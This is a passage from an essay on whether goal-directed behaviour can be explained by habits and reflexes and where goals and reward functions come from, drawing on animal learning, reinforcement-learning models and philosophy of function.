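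A machine is a clearer example because we can know its program. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a robot that moves forward, sweeps its camera round and calculates the average colour of the image. If there is enough blue, it stops, fires a laser at the blue area and then moves on. We would probably conclude that its goal is to destroy blue objects, perhaps cancer cells that a surgeon has marked with dye. But if someone projects a blue hologram, the robot fires at the hologram and ignores the projector, and if someone puts colour-reversing glasses on its camera, it fires at things that aren't blue. The robot fires at whatever looks blue through its camera, but it has no goal of reducing the amount of blue.

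So behaviour can look goal-directed in familiar conditions without a goal behind it, but the example doesn't show that all behaviour is like this. The hologram is an interesting test only because another agent could pass it. A robot that wanted less blue and understood projectors would switch the projector off. People do this all the time. Someone whose bedroom wall is lit by a neighbour's floodlight asks the neighbour to turn it off instead of attacking the wall.

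### Stored values and bare repetition

Individuals acquire habits, whereas a programmer wrote the robot's rule and evolution shaped the wasp's. A wasp can dig a burrow without practice, but a person has to develop a habit of walking to the kitchen at eleven. An explanation of behaviour that doesn't refer to goals needs habits as well as evolved reflexes to account for actions such as a rat pressing a lever, which evolution can't have prepared it to do.

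There are two main accounts of what a habit is. In the classic view from psychology, a stimulus comes to trigger a response directly, while in a newer view from reinforcement learning, the animal stores a value for each action. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021) contrast the two in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, and Collingwood (2025) regards the difference between these definitions as a basic discrepancy in the field.

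On the newer account, the rat remembers how well pressing the lever has paid, but not what it paid with. If Q is the stored value of pressing, each press changes it by

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where r is the reward and α is the learning rate. After many presses that each earned a pellet worth 1, Q is close to 1. Making the pellets unwanted while the lever is out of reach doesn't change Q, so the rat goes on pressing when the lever comes back.

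Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, built a model of the older view, in which taking an action strengthens it whatever the outcome. A simple rule of this kind is

H(a) ← H(a) + ε(c − H(a)),

where H(a) is the strength of the habit of taking action a in a given situation, c is 1 if the agent has just taken a and 0 if it did something else, and ε controls how fast the habit changes. Reward doesn't appear anywhere in the rule.

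Suppose that a mouse can go left or right when it hears a certain sound, that both habits start at 0.5, and that ε is 0.1. If the mouse goes left, H(left) rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. A second left turn raises it to 0.595, ten in a row bring it to about 0.83, and fifty to 0.997. If the mouse then has a reason to go right, H(left) falls by a tenth with each right turn, and after seven the habit favours going right.

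The rule strengthens whatever the mouse does, whether or not it is useful. For example, a mouse with only this habit might currently go left with probability H(left) = 0.6. Six times out of ten it goes left, and H(left) rises by 0.04. Four times out of ten it goes right, and H(left) falls by 0.06. The average change is 0.6 × 0.04 − 0.4 × 0.06 = 0. The mouse may eventually go the same way every time by chance, but if both habits started out equal, it is as likely to settle on the side without water as on the side with it.

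For this reason, Miller and his colleagues combine the habit system with a goal-directed one. The habit system counts every action, including those that the goal-directed system chose, so it gradually copies them. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which action A pays off half the time and action B never does. After 1,000 trials, the payoffs are swapped. The goal-directed system soon learns that B is now better, but the habit system keeps favouring A long after the swap, until the agent has chosen B fairly consistently.

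The two accounts make different predictions about a rat that has pressed a lever for food many times.

| | Pursues the food | Stored action value | Repetition only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food becomes unwanted while the lever is away | Presses less straight away | Keeps pressing at first | Keeps pressing |
| Pressing stops delivering food | Stops once it notices | Slows down as the value falls | Keeps pressing, and each press strengthens the habit |
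| It has often pressed but never got food | Has no reason to press | Has no reason to press | Has a strong habit |

Real rats eventually stop pressing when no food comes, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. But some evidence from the brain supports repetition as an account of habits. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that experimenters can make a rat's behaviour more habitual or more goal-directed by inactivating particular regions. Researchers tend to find signals of stored action values in the regions that support goal-directed behaviour. Stored values may therefore be a quick way of pursuing goals rather than the basis of habits.

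Balleine disagrees that habits are free of value. *Hierarchical Action Control*, by Balleine and Dezfouli, describes an experiment in which rats learned two sequences of actions for different rewards. Devaluing one reward reduced how often the rats performed the sequence that produced it, but not how often they performed the individual actions, which therefore looked habitual. Similarly, a regular tea drinker may decide to make tea for a reason, after which each step, from putting the teabag in the pot to pouring the water, triggers the next. A goal starts habits of this kind, which then run by themselves.

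### Rats that keep pressing

The classic evidence for habits comes from outcome devaluation. In 1982, Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500. After he made the pellets unwanted, only the first group pressed less. The second group would hardly eat the pellets, yet they kept pressing the lever that used to produce them. This behaviour is hard to explain by goals, but both accounts of habit explain it well.

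But habit formation depends on more than the number of repetitions. Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Bad habits–good goals*, explain that habits form more readily when a press produces food only after a variable delay, say of 30 seconds on average, than when one press in ten produces food on average. Pressing faster gets a rat hardly any more food when there is a delay, but it does get more when food depends on the number of presses. The repetition rule alone can't explain the difference, because it treats every press the same way. Miller and colleagues can reproduce it because their model also contains a goal-directed system, whose influence varies. Giannone and colleagues add that some recent animal experiments have failed to produce habits through long training.

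### Five failures with people

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show the same effect in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 16 people for one day and 15 for three days to press keys for two snacks. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The people who had trained for three days were less likely to stop pressing for that snack.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to produce such an effect, all unsuccessful. In one of them, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks. A white rectangle on the left of a screen meant that a shock to the left wrist was coming, and the student could prevent it by pressing a left foot pedal within three quarters of a second. The right side worked in the same way, and a rectangle in the middle meant that the student was safe.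 One group practised with each signal twice and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the machine and told the students that it would get no more shocks.

A student with a habit should have kept pressing the useless pedal when its signal appeared, but more practice did not make this more likely. More practice also had no such effect in a version with loud noises, in a task with rewards, or in two attempts to repeat the snack experiment. Each group had at least 24 people, more than Tricomi's groups, so bad luck is not a very good explanation for these results.

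We can't conclude that people have no habits. Thirty-three presses in one sitting are few compared with years of locking the same front door, and everyone is likely to notice an experimenter disconnecting their wrist. Both the brief training and the obvious change would make goal-directed control easier.

The failures also affect how we should interpret other experiments. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do badly on devaluation tests, and some researchers have taken this to mean that they form habits too easily. If practice makes no difference to the result, their goal-directed control may be weak instead. Anyone who fails such a test might have a habit, but they might also be confused or have forgotten which action leads to which outcome.

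### Later attempts

Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, ran the experiment outside the laboratory, using a phone game in which a spaceship landed on a planet to dig for gold worth real money. Players could open the game whenever they liked. Each visit cost one unit of gold, took about ten seconds and, about a third of the time, earned 15 units. On the third day for one group, and the tenth for two others, players received a message that their warehouse was full, which meant that further visits that day would cost gold and earn nothing.

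We calculate from Gera and colleagues' estimates that visits fell to about 12% of the previous day's level after short training. After long training, they fell to about 23% in one group and 28% in the other. Longer training made people more persistent, and a difference this large would arise by chance in only about one in eighty such experiments. But even people who had played for over a week mostly stopped when there was nothing to gain.

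There are also reasons for caution. Gera and colleagues' preregistered statistical model didn't fit the data, so they had to choose another. The score they had designed to measure how far each person adapted was about the same after short training (0.47 on average) and long training (0.45). In an exploratory analysis, the scores after long training did seem to come from two groups of people, one habitual and one goal-directed, so long practice may produce habits in some people and not in others.

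*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) tested the repetition account more directly. In most experiments, people choose more rewarding options more often, so frequency and value rise together. Nebe and colleagues designed one task that varied frequency and value separately and another that gave no external reward for choices. In the second task, they told participants which options to choose and how often. After several days of training, the options that people had chosen more often produced stronger habits.

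This is good evidence that a habit can grow without a reward for each action, but not that it can grow without a goal, because the participants made their choices to follow instructions, in a study that paid them by the hour. Nebe and colleagues also gave the same people four older tests of habit and some questionnaires about their daily lives. They found no sign that the different tests measured the same thing, and no relation between the tests and the habits people reported, so psychologists may be using the word "habit" for several processes. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also finds that people tend to repeat earlier choices regardless of their value, and suggests that this may contribute to habits.

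Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that habits are unaffected by the value of their outcomes. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, taught 41 people that certain shapes went with certain invented currencies, and separately that certain buttons earned those currencies. When a shape appeared, people tended to press the button for the matching currency, although they had never practised that shape and button together. After the experimenters announced that one of the currencies was worthless, its shape no longer had this effect.

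Eder and colleagues had expected that when people held back from pressing, activity would increase in a part of the brain that seems to determine when self-control is worth the effort. It decreased instead. Apparently the currency's new value had removed the urge to press, so people weren't struggling against it. However, the participants hadn't repeated a response to a shape hundreds of times, so a defender of the classic view can argue that these weren't habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019), the review behind this work, reports that similar tendencies usually survive a weak devaluation, such as eating one's fill of chocolate, but not a complete one.

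Some psychologists conclude that habits depend on goals. Melnikoff and colleagues describe a proposal by Bernhard Hommel that people always choose actions by their current goals, and that one of these goals is to act quickly and easily. On his view, people prefer practised actions because they are quick and easy. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* argues against this, citing direct tests in which habits did not depend on such hidden goals. Hommel's proposal also has the problem we saw with Hume's calm passions, because a goal of acting easily would fit almost any habit.

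### A dopamine signal for actions

The best evidence that brains use something like the repetition rule comes from mice. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025), thirsty mice put their noses into a central port and heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones. The tones determined whether they could then get water from the left or the right port.

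Greenstreet and colleagues measured dopamine in the tail (back end) of the striatum. Dopamine there rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to the water. They think it signals an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and what it was expected to do in that situation. In the repetition rule, this is the term c − H(a). The error is large the first time a mouse goes left after a high tone, and close to 0 once going left has become routine.

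Several results fit this. The dopamine response to the turn shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in how they moved didn't explain the decrease. The response was also smaller if the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. When the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the response grew again, even though the movement was familiar. Tripling the water at one port didn't clearly change the response. In another part of the striatum, dopamine behaved like an ordinary reward prediction error.

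To test whether the dopamine signal drives learning, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to release extra dopamine in the tail of the striatum just as a sound cued a turn to the side opposite the stimulation. Over the session, the mice increasingly chose that side. The light didn't affect the choice on the same trial, which suggests that it strengthened a link for later use and didn't directly cause the turn. It also didn't make resting mice move, and they showed no preference for places where they received it. Releasing dopamine in the same region when the mice reached the water port had no effect on their choices.

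In simulations, a model that learned only by repetition kept choosing at random. A model that learned only from reward mastered the task, and one with both systems learned faster. The mice seem to have used both. Switching off cells in the tail had little effect early in training, but it disrupted the mice's choices more and more once they were right over 65% of the time. Mice with damage to the tail before training learned more slowly and never got as good as the others.

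The same region also responds to threats, though Greenstreet and colleagues suspect that different neurons carry the two signals. If they are right about the action signal, the brain can build a habit without recording what the action was worth. The mice still needed something else to determine which action to repeat before habit could preserve it. In this task, that was their wish for water, or at least a system that learned from water.

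### New needs and new routes

Habits explain very well why an animal keeps doing something that has become pointless, but they are much worse at explaining why it changes its behaviour at once for a good reason. The rats that ran to the salt lever as soon as they lacked sodium had neither a habit of approaching it nor an evolved reflex to do so. They had to combine their new need with what they had learned about that lever.

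New routes raise the same difficulty. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes a test in which people watch someone take the shortest path home from work either twice or eight times, then predict what she will do when a shortcut opens. The reasoning is that someone who plans should take the shortcut whatever she did before, while someone with a habit should keep to the old path, especially after eight trips. People do both. A commuter may walk past a new shortcut for a week without thinking, then use it the first time she is late.

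Goals also explain why an agent sometimes takes a detour on purpose. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a simulated agent that starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze, with a reward in the left or right arm. A coloured sign at the bottom indicates which arm is correct. If the reward is equally likely to be in either arm, an agent that always heads straight for the same one fails half the time. The simulated agent first goes down to the sign, even though there is no reward there. When the reward has stayed in the same place for about twenty trials, the agent stops checking the sign and goes straight to the reward, and this routine can become a habit.

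A defender of tendencies can reply that, with enough rules, an agent without goals would behave just like one with goals. We could give the agent two rules, "go to the sign first" and "then turn according to the colour". We could also give the commuter a rule for shortcuts and the rat a rule for each possible need.

This is correct in principle, but the number of rules soon becomes enormous. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works in a building with ten rooms. The robot and its dock can each be in any room, and each of ten doors can be open or shut. That makes 10 × 10 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 situations, and an eleventh door would double that. A robot with a rule for every situation would always take the best route, but a robot that plans could do the same with a map, the location of the dock and one method of searching for a path.

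The rules also have to be acquired somehow. Repetition can strengthen a response only in a situation that the individual has met, and selection can do so only if its ancestors met something similar. No robot or rat would live long enough to practise all 102,400. An engineer could write the whole list in advance, but she would have to work out the routes, so she would be doing the planning. If she then put a new wall across one of the rooms, thousands of rules would need correcting, whereas the planning robot would only have to learn that the wall was there.

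Suppose, however, that someone supplies a complete list, with a rule for every possible need and change. The two robots would then always behave alike, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem we could not tell from their behaviour which of them had a goal. They would still work differently. The planner stores one location that affects every route, so changing it redirects all the planner's behaviour, while the other robot has no single item that could be changed to the same effect. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up its replies in a huge list. He argued that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

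The evidence supports only a partial replacement of goals by habits and reflexes. These account for some behaviour that looks purposeful, but neither alone can explain how a rat adjusts at once to a new need. A planner is also made of simple tendencies, since each neuron or line of code responds to its input in a fixed way and has no goal of its own. This may be how goals are possible. But if tendencies arranged to represent an outcome and compare ways of reaching it amount to having a goal, then they explain goals rather than replace them.

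### Motivation or only movement

A habit, as Miller and colleagues describe it, includes a situation, a response and the strength of the link between them, but no outcome. It can make an animal move without motivating it, because it gives the animal nothing to move for.

Stored action values are a harder case because a rat that has only these values still ranks pressing above doing nothing, unlike the robot with the laser. Yet the stored number would be the same whether pressing had brought food, water or relief from pain. Pressing itself would be a very odd goal, since the rat would lose interest in it if enough presses went unrewarded. It seems better to describe a stored value as the remnant of a motive, left after the animal has lost track of what it was pressing for.

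The mice in the dopamine experiment didn't seek out the signal that strengthened their responses. A signal can therefore build a habit even if the animal doesn't want that signal, and the habit itself doesn't have to include a desire.

In people, habits and goals are often mixed. Melnikoff and colleagues mention that about 70% of smokers say they want to stop, while fewer than one in ten manage it in a given year, and they think habits deserve much of the blame. Some of the blame surely belongs to craving, which is a strong motive. A purer example of habit is a woman who sets out for the shops on a Saturday and finds herself driving towards her office. She doesn't want to be at the office, and she turns round when she notices. She took that road out of habit, but the habit gave her no reason to stay on it, and if habits were all she had, noticing the mistake would have given her no reason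 to turn round. She might come to enjoy that road and want to drive along it for its own sake, but she would then have acquired a new goal, and the repetition rule doesn't describe how that could happen.

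## How a process without goals can produce an agent that has them

A woman who drives along a road out of habit may come to love it, and she then has a new goal. If she learned to love the road, the learning process must have had a standard by which something about the drive counted as a success. If she learned that standard too, the earlier learning needed a standard of its own.

The theorem about goals and rewards doesn't stop this regress. David Abel called the origin of preferences a separate question in a March 2026 discussion that Hadi describes in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*.

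### Why learning can't choose its own standard

In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argued that a reward function has to exist before the learning it governs, and that this learning can't change it. Suppose an agent's reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent will choose cheese unless it makes a mistake or doesn't know which action leads to cheese. It also can't learn to swap the two numbers, because it would have to judge the swap by its current rewards, which give 0 for the grapes it would choose afterwards.

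Sripada thinks this is true of machine learning in general. An objective defines success, and learning changes the parameters to achieve it.

An engineer might try to solve this problem with a higher-order reward function, which rewards the agent for adopting one ordinary reward function over another. If the higher-order function favoured rewarding grapes over rewarding cheese, the agent could learn to stop pursuing cheese. Sripada replies that somebody would then have to specify the higher-order function in advance, and that it would limit which ordinary reward functions the agent could knowingly choose. A third level would have the same problem.

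People who start with different opinions tend to agree after enough evidence, unless some of them started out certain. Sripada also considers whether agents with different rewards might likewise end up with the same, correct aims. He answers that this comparison matches up the wrong parts. Opinions correspond to the agent's policy, which learning does change, while the reward function corresponds to the rule that scores opinions for accuracy, and evidence doesn't change that rule.

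Sripada concludes that such agents can't be truly responsible for what they do, which is a separate question. His point about learning is convincing, but it doesn't apply to every kind of change. A brain injury or puberty can change what someone enjoys without the result having to be judged an improvement. The regress therefore ends wherever a standard comes from a process other than learning by a standard. Evolution is the obvious candidate. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, nature doesn't define a reward function for organisms, so evolution must have produced some kind of intrinsic preferences.

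### Selecting a reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave a formula for this idea:

r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(h)].

R is the set of reward functions that a learning agent could have. The history h is what happens when the agent learns from reward function r in an environment drawn at random, and F(h) is that history's fitness, which the agent never receives. The best reward function, r*, is the one whose histories have the highest average fitness.

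The experiment used a simulated grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Whenever the agent ate, it stopped being hungry for one step, and its fitness rose by 1. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after each drink the agent had a 0.1 probability per step of becoming thirsty again. The agent lived for 75,000 steps and had to learn where the food and the water were.

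Singh and colleagues compared 3,240 reward functions. The obvious choice is to reward the agent only for not being hungry, since nothing else counts towards fitness, but agents with rewards like this did very badly. The best reward function was this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent lost an extra 0.04 of reward at each step if it was also thirsty. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone had a penalty of this kind. The size of the penalty mattered, because some agents were rewarded so much for not being thirsty that they ate too little.

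This is probably because a drink benefits the agent only several steps later, when it gets back to the food, and a learner takes a long time to connect the two. A small penalty for thirst gives the agent an immediate reason to drink. The reward function penalises thirst in itself, even though thirst affects fitness only by preventing the agent from eating.

In another experiment, food appeared in boxes, but only in the second half of each life. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding from the start. The agents spent the first half of their lives opening boxes with no food in them, which an observer might have called curiosity, and when the food came they already knew how to get it.

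This process found a reward function that nobody had written, but Singh and colleagues supplied the learning rule, the signals for hunger and thirst, the list of candidate reward functions and, most importantly, the definition of fitness. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya instead used simulated births and deaths to select reward functions. Their agents have to keep up their energy to live longer and have more children, and each child inherits its parent's reward function with random changes. The researchers still had to write the rules for energy, birth and death, but those rules describe the agents' environment more than they set a goal.

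A selected reward function suits the conditions it was selected under and may fail in others. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for innate drives that would help agents to solve puzzles with keys and locked doors. Each candidate had four needs, which the agent could relieve by seeing something new, picking an object up, dropping it, or opening or closing a door or box. The best candidate also helped with a puzzle that the search hadn't included, though only 4 of 20 agents mastered it. Metoyer then retrained agents with the same drives on one of the original puzzles and gave them a free action that set all their needs to zero. Their average success rate during training fell from 83% to 14%. This shortcut hadn't existed during the search, so the search hadn't selected against drives that it could satisfy. Artificial sweeteners exploit our taste for sweetness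 in a similar way.

### Rewards from the state of the body

Real animals have needs because their bodies stop working outside certain limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward in terms of these needs. Each regulated variable, such as body temperature or blood sugar, has a set point. The animal's drive D measures how far it is from all its set points together, and the reward of an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

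D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D before − D after.

Here hᵢ is the current level of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are constants that determine how quickly the drive grows. The simplest useful case has one variable, with n = 2 and m = 1, so the drive is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 2.

- From 6 to 8, the drive falls from 16 to 4, and the meal earns 12.
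- From 8 to 10, the drive falls from 4 to 0, and the meal earns 4.
- From 10 to 12, the drive rises from 0 to 4, and the meal costs 4.

The same food is very rewarding to a hungry animal and unpleasant to a full one, although nothing about the food has changed.

Keramati and Gutkin prefer constants with n > m > 1, because one need then reduces the appeal of satisfying another. With n = 4 and m = 2, the meal that takes a hungry animal from 6 to 8 still gives a reward of 12 if the animal has no other needs. But if its water level is also 4 units from its set point, the meal reduces the drive only from about 22.6 to 16.5, so the reward is about 6.1. This fits a good deal of evidence, for example that very hungry animals lose interest in sex.

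They also prove that an animal that maximises this kind of reward keeps itself as close as possible to its set points, provided that it discounts later rewards. Without discounting, going from 10 to 12 and back would give a reward of −4 and then 4, for a total of 0. Staying at 10 also gives 0, so the animal would have no reason to avoid the detour, or a much longer and more dangerous one.

The animal doesn't need to know about any set point. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water they could drink, but not for water that went straight to the stomach through a tube. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much an outcome will reduce a need. The set point then explains why drinking is rewarding, though the animal may want only to drink.

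This route begins with a lot already in place, including the sensors, tastes, learning rule and set points. Some biologists doubt that set points exist as separate items in the body. A stable weight, for instance, may in their view only be the level at which opposing processes balance, as a ball comes to rest at the bottom of a valley. Keramati and Gutkin reply that we can always describe such a balance by an energy function and call its lowest point the set point. That is true, but we can describe the ball the same way, so the description alone doesn't give anything a goal. The theory is more than a redescription because it includes the claim that the animal's brain computes a reward from the body's distance to the set point and learns from that reward.

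### What evolution needs first

Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points, n and m as quantities that evolution can adjust. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon object that this only moves the regress back a step. Evolution by natural selection can't begin until there are things that maintain and copy themselves, so it can't explain where the first ones came from. Making an agent curious doesn't end the regress either, because its engineers have chosen that curiosity for it.

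Hamidi and Deacon think the explanation must ultimately rest on thermodynamics. Under the second law, order decays unless something maintains it. A candle flame keeps its shape for a while by using up the wax it depends on. A bacterium also uses energy, but part of its activity preserves the conditions it needs to continue.

Deacon's theory of "autogenesis" describes how chemistry without goals could produce an agent that has them. In one process, molecules speed up each other's production. In another, molecules assemble themselves into a container. Either process alone would soon use up the conditions it needs. But if the first produces the material for the second, containers tend to form around the molecules of the first process and keep them together. When a container breaks, the reactions start again and build a new one. Hamidi and Deacon argue that such a unit can succeed or fail at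 persisting, so its norms are its own rather than a designer's.

They acknowledge that they haven't shown how this leads to selection in a brain, and that so minimal a notion of agency isn't a satisfying account of people. Even in the minimal case, a unit that breaks up and doesn't re-form has only stopped existing, as a flame does when it goes out. Calling this a failure assumes that the unit is supposed to persist. Unlike the flame's activity, the unit's does tend to restore its own conditions, and that may be what evolution needed to get started. But the unit can't rank outcomes, so it still has no goals in the strict sense.

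### Copying without a fitness function

Computer experiments suggest that the first step, from disorder to copying, may be easier than it sounds. In "Computational Life" (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and other researchers at Google started with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. In every round, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite parts of itself, and then separated them. Nothing scored the programs, and the researchers didn't select any.

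For a long time, most of the programs did very little. But in about 40% of runs, programs that copied themselves over their partners emerged within 16,000 rounds and soon filled the memory. This could happen even without random mutations, because the programs changed each other. Variants that copied themselves better then replaced earlier ones, so selection occurred without a fitness function.

The language already had an instruction for copying a byte, and the researchers provided the electricity and the interpreter, the software that carries out the instructions. No replicators arose in another, extremely simple language. Hamidi and Deacon would probably say the most important omission is an explanation of the interpreter, since they complain that theories that begin with DNA or RNA don't explain what reads it.

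Agüera y Arcas has since built a broader theory on these results in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He argues that life is a form of computation, and that function first appears with things that copy themselves. Damaging an instruction stops a replicator from working, but a random string of bytes has no function that damage could disrupt.

None of the programs represented an outcome or chose between ways of reaching it. Like the growing ice crystal, they had a goal only in the sense that an observer can say what they propagated. The experiments on reward functions start at a much later stage, with learners that somebody has already built. Each stage looks possible without a prior goal, but these experiments don't show how copying could lead to learning, a large step that took evolution on Earth a very long time.

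### Whether a function is an "ought"

If selection gives things functions that they can fail to perform, it might seem to have produced an "ought". The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed the best-known account of this kind in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her account, a heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts' pumping helps explain why there are hearts today. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't why they spread. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function, so we can say that it malfunctions. Things can even have a function that they rarely perform. For example, most sperm never fertilise an egg.

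So a heart can fail to meet a standard. The same is true of a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest. On Millikan's account, this behaviour has a function, and a chick too weak to do it fails by the standard its ancestors set. But it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to help the chick, or that it would be bad if the other eggs survived. To say that the behaviour has the function of emptying the nest is to make a claim about what happened to earlier cuckoos, and Russell's theorem applies to it as it does to any other factual claim. Millikan herself describes her biological norms as non-evaluative, meaning that they are standards from which things can depart, not judgements about what is good.

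Function doesn't determine what an agent wants, either, and an agent might want things without having any functions. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact copy of him. The copy has no ancestors or past, so its parts have no functions in Millikan's sense, and Millikan accepts that it has no beliefs or desires.

Yet this creature would walk to the fridge when its stomach was empty, and would go to a shop instead if someone told it the food had gone off. It would pass an outcome devaluation test as easily as Davidson would. Millikan can reply that without a history, nothing makes it true that the creature's inner states are about food, or that they are ever mistaken. That is a serious problem for theories of representation. But for explaining action, it seems better to say that the way agents work now makes it true that they have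 goals, and that history explains how ordinary agents came to have them.

### Learning what food is worth

An animal inherits needs but may have to learn what to pursue to satisfy them. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment that Bernard Balleine published in 1992. He trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for a food they had never tried, either high-protein pellets or a starchy solution. He then made some of the rats hungry and tested them all with the lever, which no longer delivered food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. But rats that had already eaten the food while hungry did adjust their pressing to its current value.

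The same happened when rats went from hungry to full. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) reports that Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then let some eat their fill. In a test without food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing delivered food again, the full rats stopped after a few tries, apparently because they had learned they no longer enjoyed the food.

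Young animals seem to have to learn to seek food when hungry and water when thirsty. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes studies in which hungry rat pups didn't look for food unless they had eaten it before while hungry. Thirsty pups likewise didn't look for water without earlier experience of it. Rats deprived of food for the first time ate less than they needed, but they soon learned to eat more.

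Burton and Balleine attribute this to a link between a food's taste, smell and feel and an internal state that responds to nutrients. At first, the animal chews and swallows only when it is in contact with food. When it eats in a state of need, it learns to connect the food's taste, smell and feel with relief, and can then pursue the food from a distance. The pup therefore has hunger and reflexes before it has the goal of getting food.

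This is good evidence that an animal can acquire a particular goal without reasoning its way to it from another goal, but it isn't an example of an animal starting without any goals. Food was already better for the hungry pup than no food, in the sense that its nervous system would respond differently to the two. The pup resembles a system that already has a goal but discovers it only by eating.

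### Valuing a cue for itself

Other goals are less closely tied to the body. Rigoli describes an experiment by John Parkinson and colleagues in which rats repeatedly saw a visual cue and then got sugar solution. The experimenters then paired the sugar with a drug that made the rats ill. When they later gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no sugar, the rats pressed it again and again.

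They weren't pressing the lever to get sugar, which they had learned to associate with being ill, and they had no habit of pressing it, since it was new to them. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself. He thinks the brain stores a value for the cue while the cue still predicts something good, and later treats that value as part of its reward function. He thinks people can also adopt goals by imitating others.

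This looks like a direct challenge to Sripada, who thinks learning can't alter the reward function. But Sripada allows that people become attached to new things. His example is someone who comes to care about the Detroit Lions, an American football team, because he innately likes athletic displays and the company of his father and friends. By a "prespecified reward function", Sripada means the innate basis from which such attachments develop.

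The two therefore disagree less than they seem to. The prediction errors that gave the cue its value began with an innate reward, which the rat didn't choose, and repeatedly presenting the cue without any innate reward eventually weakens its effect. But Rigoli is right that something the rat at first ignored became something it would work for, even after the original reason had gone. It would be misleading to say that the rat is now working for sugar.

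Hamidi and Deacon mention a more radical possibility, based on some neuroscientists' suggestion that patterns of activity in a single brain copy themselves, vary and compete. If some of those patterns worked as reward functions, selection could produce new ones within a lifetime. A brain could then change its standards without using them to guide learning, but Hamidi and Deacon offer no evidence that this happens.

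### Goals adopted from one's own past

People also pursue abstract ends, such as respecting tradition, that no cue could represent. Rigoli speculates that someone who has learned to value religious services, traditional clothes and obedience to parents may infer what these have in common and from then on pursue tradition for its own sake.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen builds a theory on this kind of inference in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*. He hypothesises that people look at their past behaviour as if it came from a coherent agent, infer what that agent was trying to do, and adopt that as their own goal. The agent is fictitious, because the behaviour may have come from reflexes, moods and imitation. But once people adopt its supposed goal, they pursue it more consistently than before, which gives them more behaviour to interpret.

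One of Benson-Tilsen's examples is the "foot in the door" effect. People who have agreed to display a small sign for a cause are more likely to agree later to a large, ugly one. Perhaps they think, "I did something for this, so it must matter to me." He notes that the opposite also happens, when people treat a good deed as permission to do a bad one.

A rival explanation is signalling, in which people act consistently so that others will think well of them. The theories predict different behaviour in private, where someone who has really adopted the goal should keep pursuing it, but someone who only wants to impress others has much less reason to.

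The greatest difficulty is that past behaviour fits too many goals. Babies pay special attention to snakes and spiders but don't clearly fear them, whereas many adults fear them. Benson-Tilsen suggests that children might notice their own interest and conclude that these animals are dangerous. But as he admits, they might just as well conclude that snakes are good to eat, and babies also stare at faces without deciding that faces are a threat. He quotes Sam Eisenstat's remark that "interpretation needs a criterion". Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem explains this need, because it shows that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function unless we make assumptions about the agent.

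The person must therefore already have a way to choose between interpretations and a disposition to adopt the one they choose. Newborns also start with a lot already in place. Benson-Tilsen's list includes pain, hunger, emotions, reflexes and interests.

A simpler machine could in principle begin with less. Suppose an engineer gives the twitching robot two programs. One finds the shortest way to describe the robot's movements as the pursuit of some outcome, and the other is a planner that then pursues that outcome. If the robot has twitched mostly to the left, it may start trying to reach the left-hand wall. It would then have a goal that nobody, including the engineer, chose for it. But the engineer would have had to build in the planner, a language for describing possible outcomes, and the preference for short descriptions.

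### Goals from prediction

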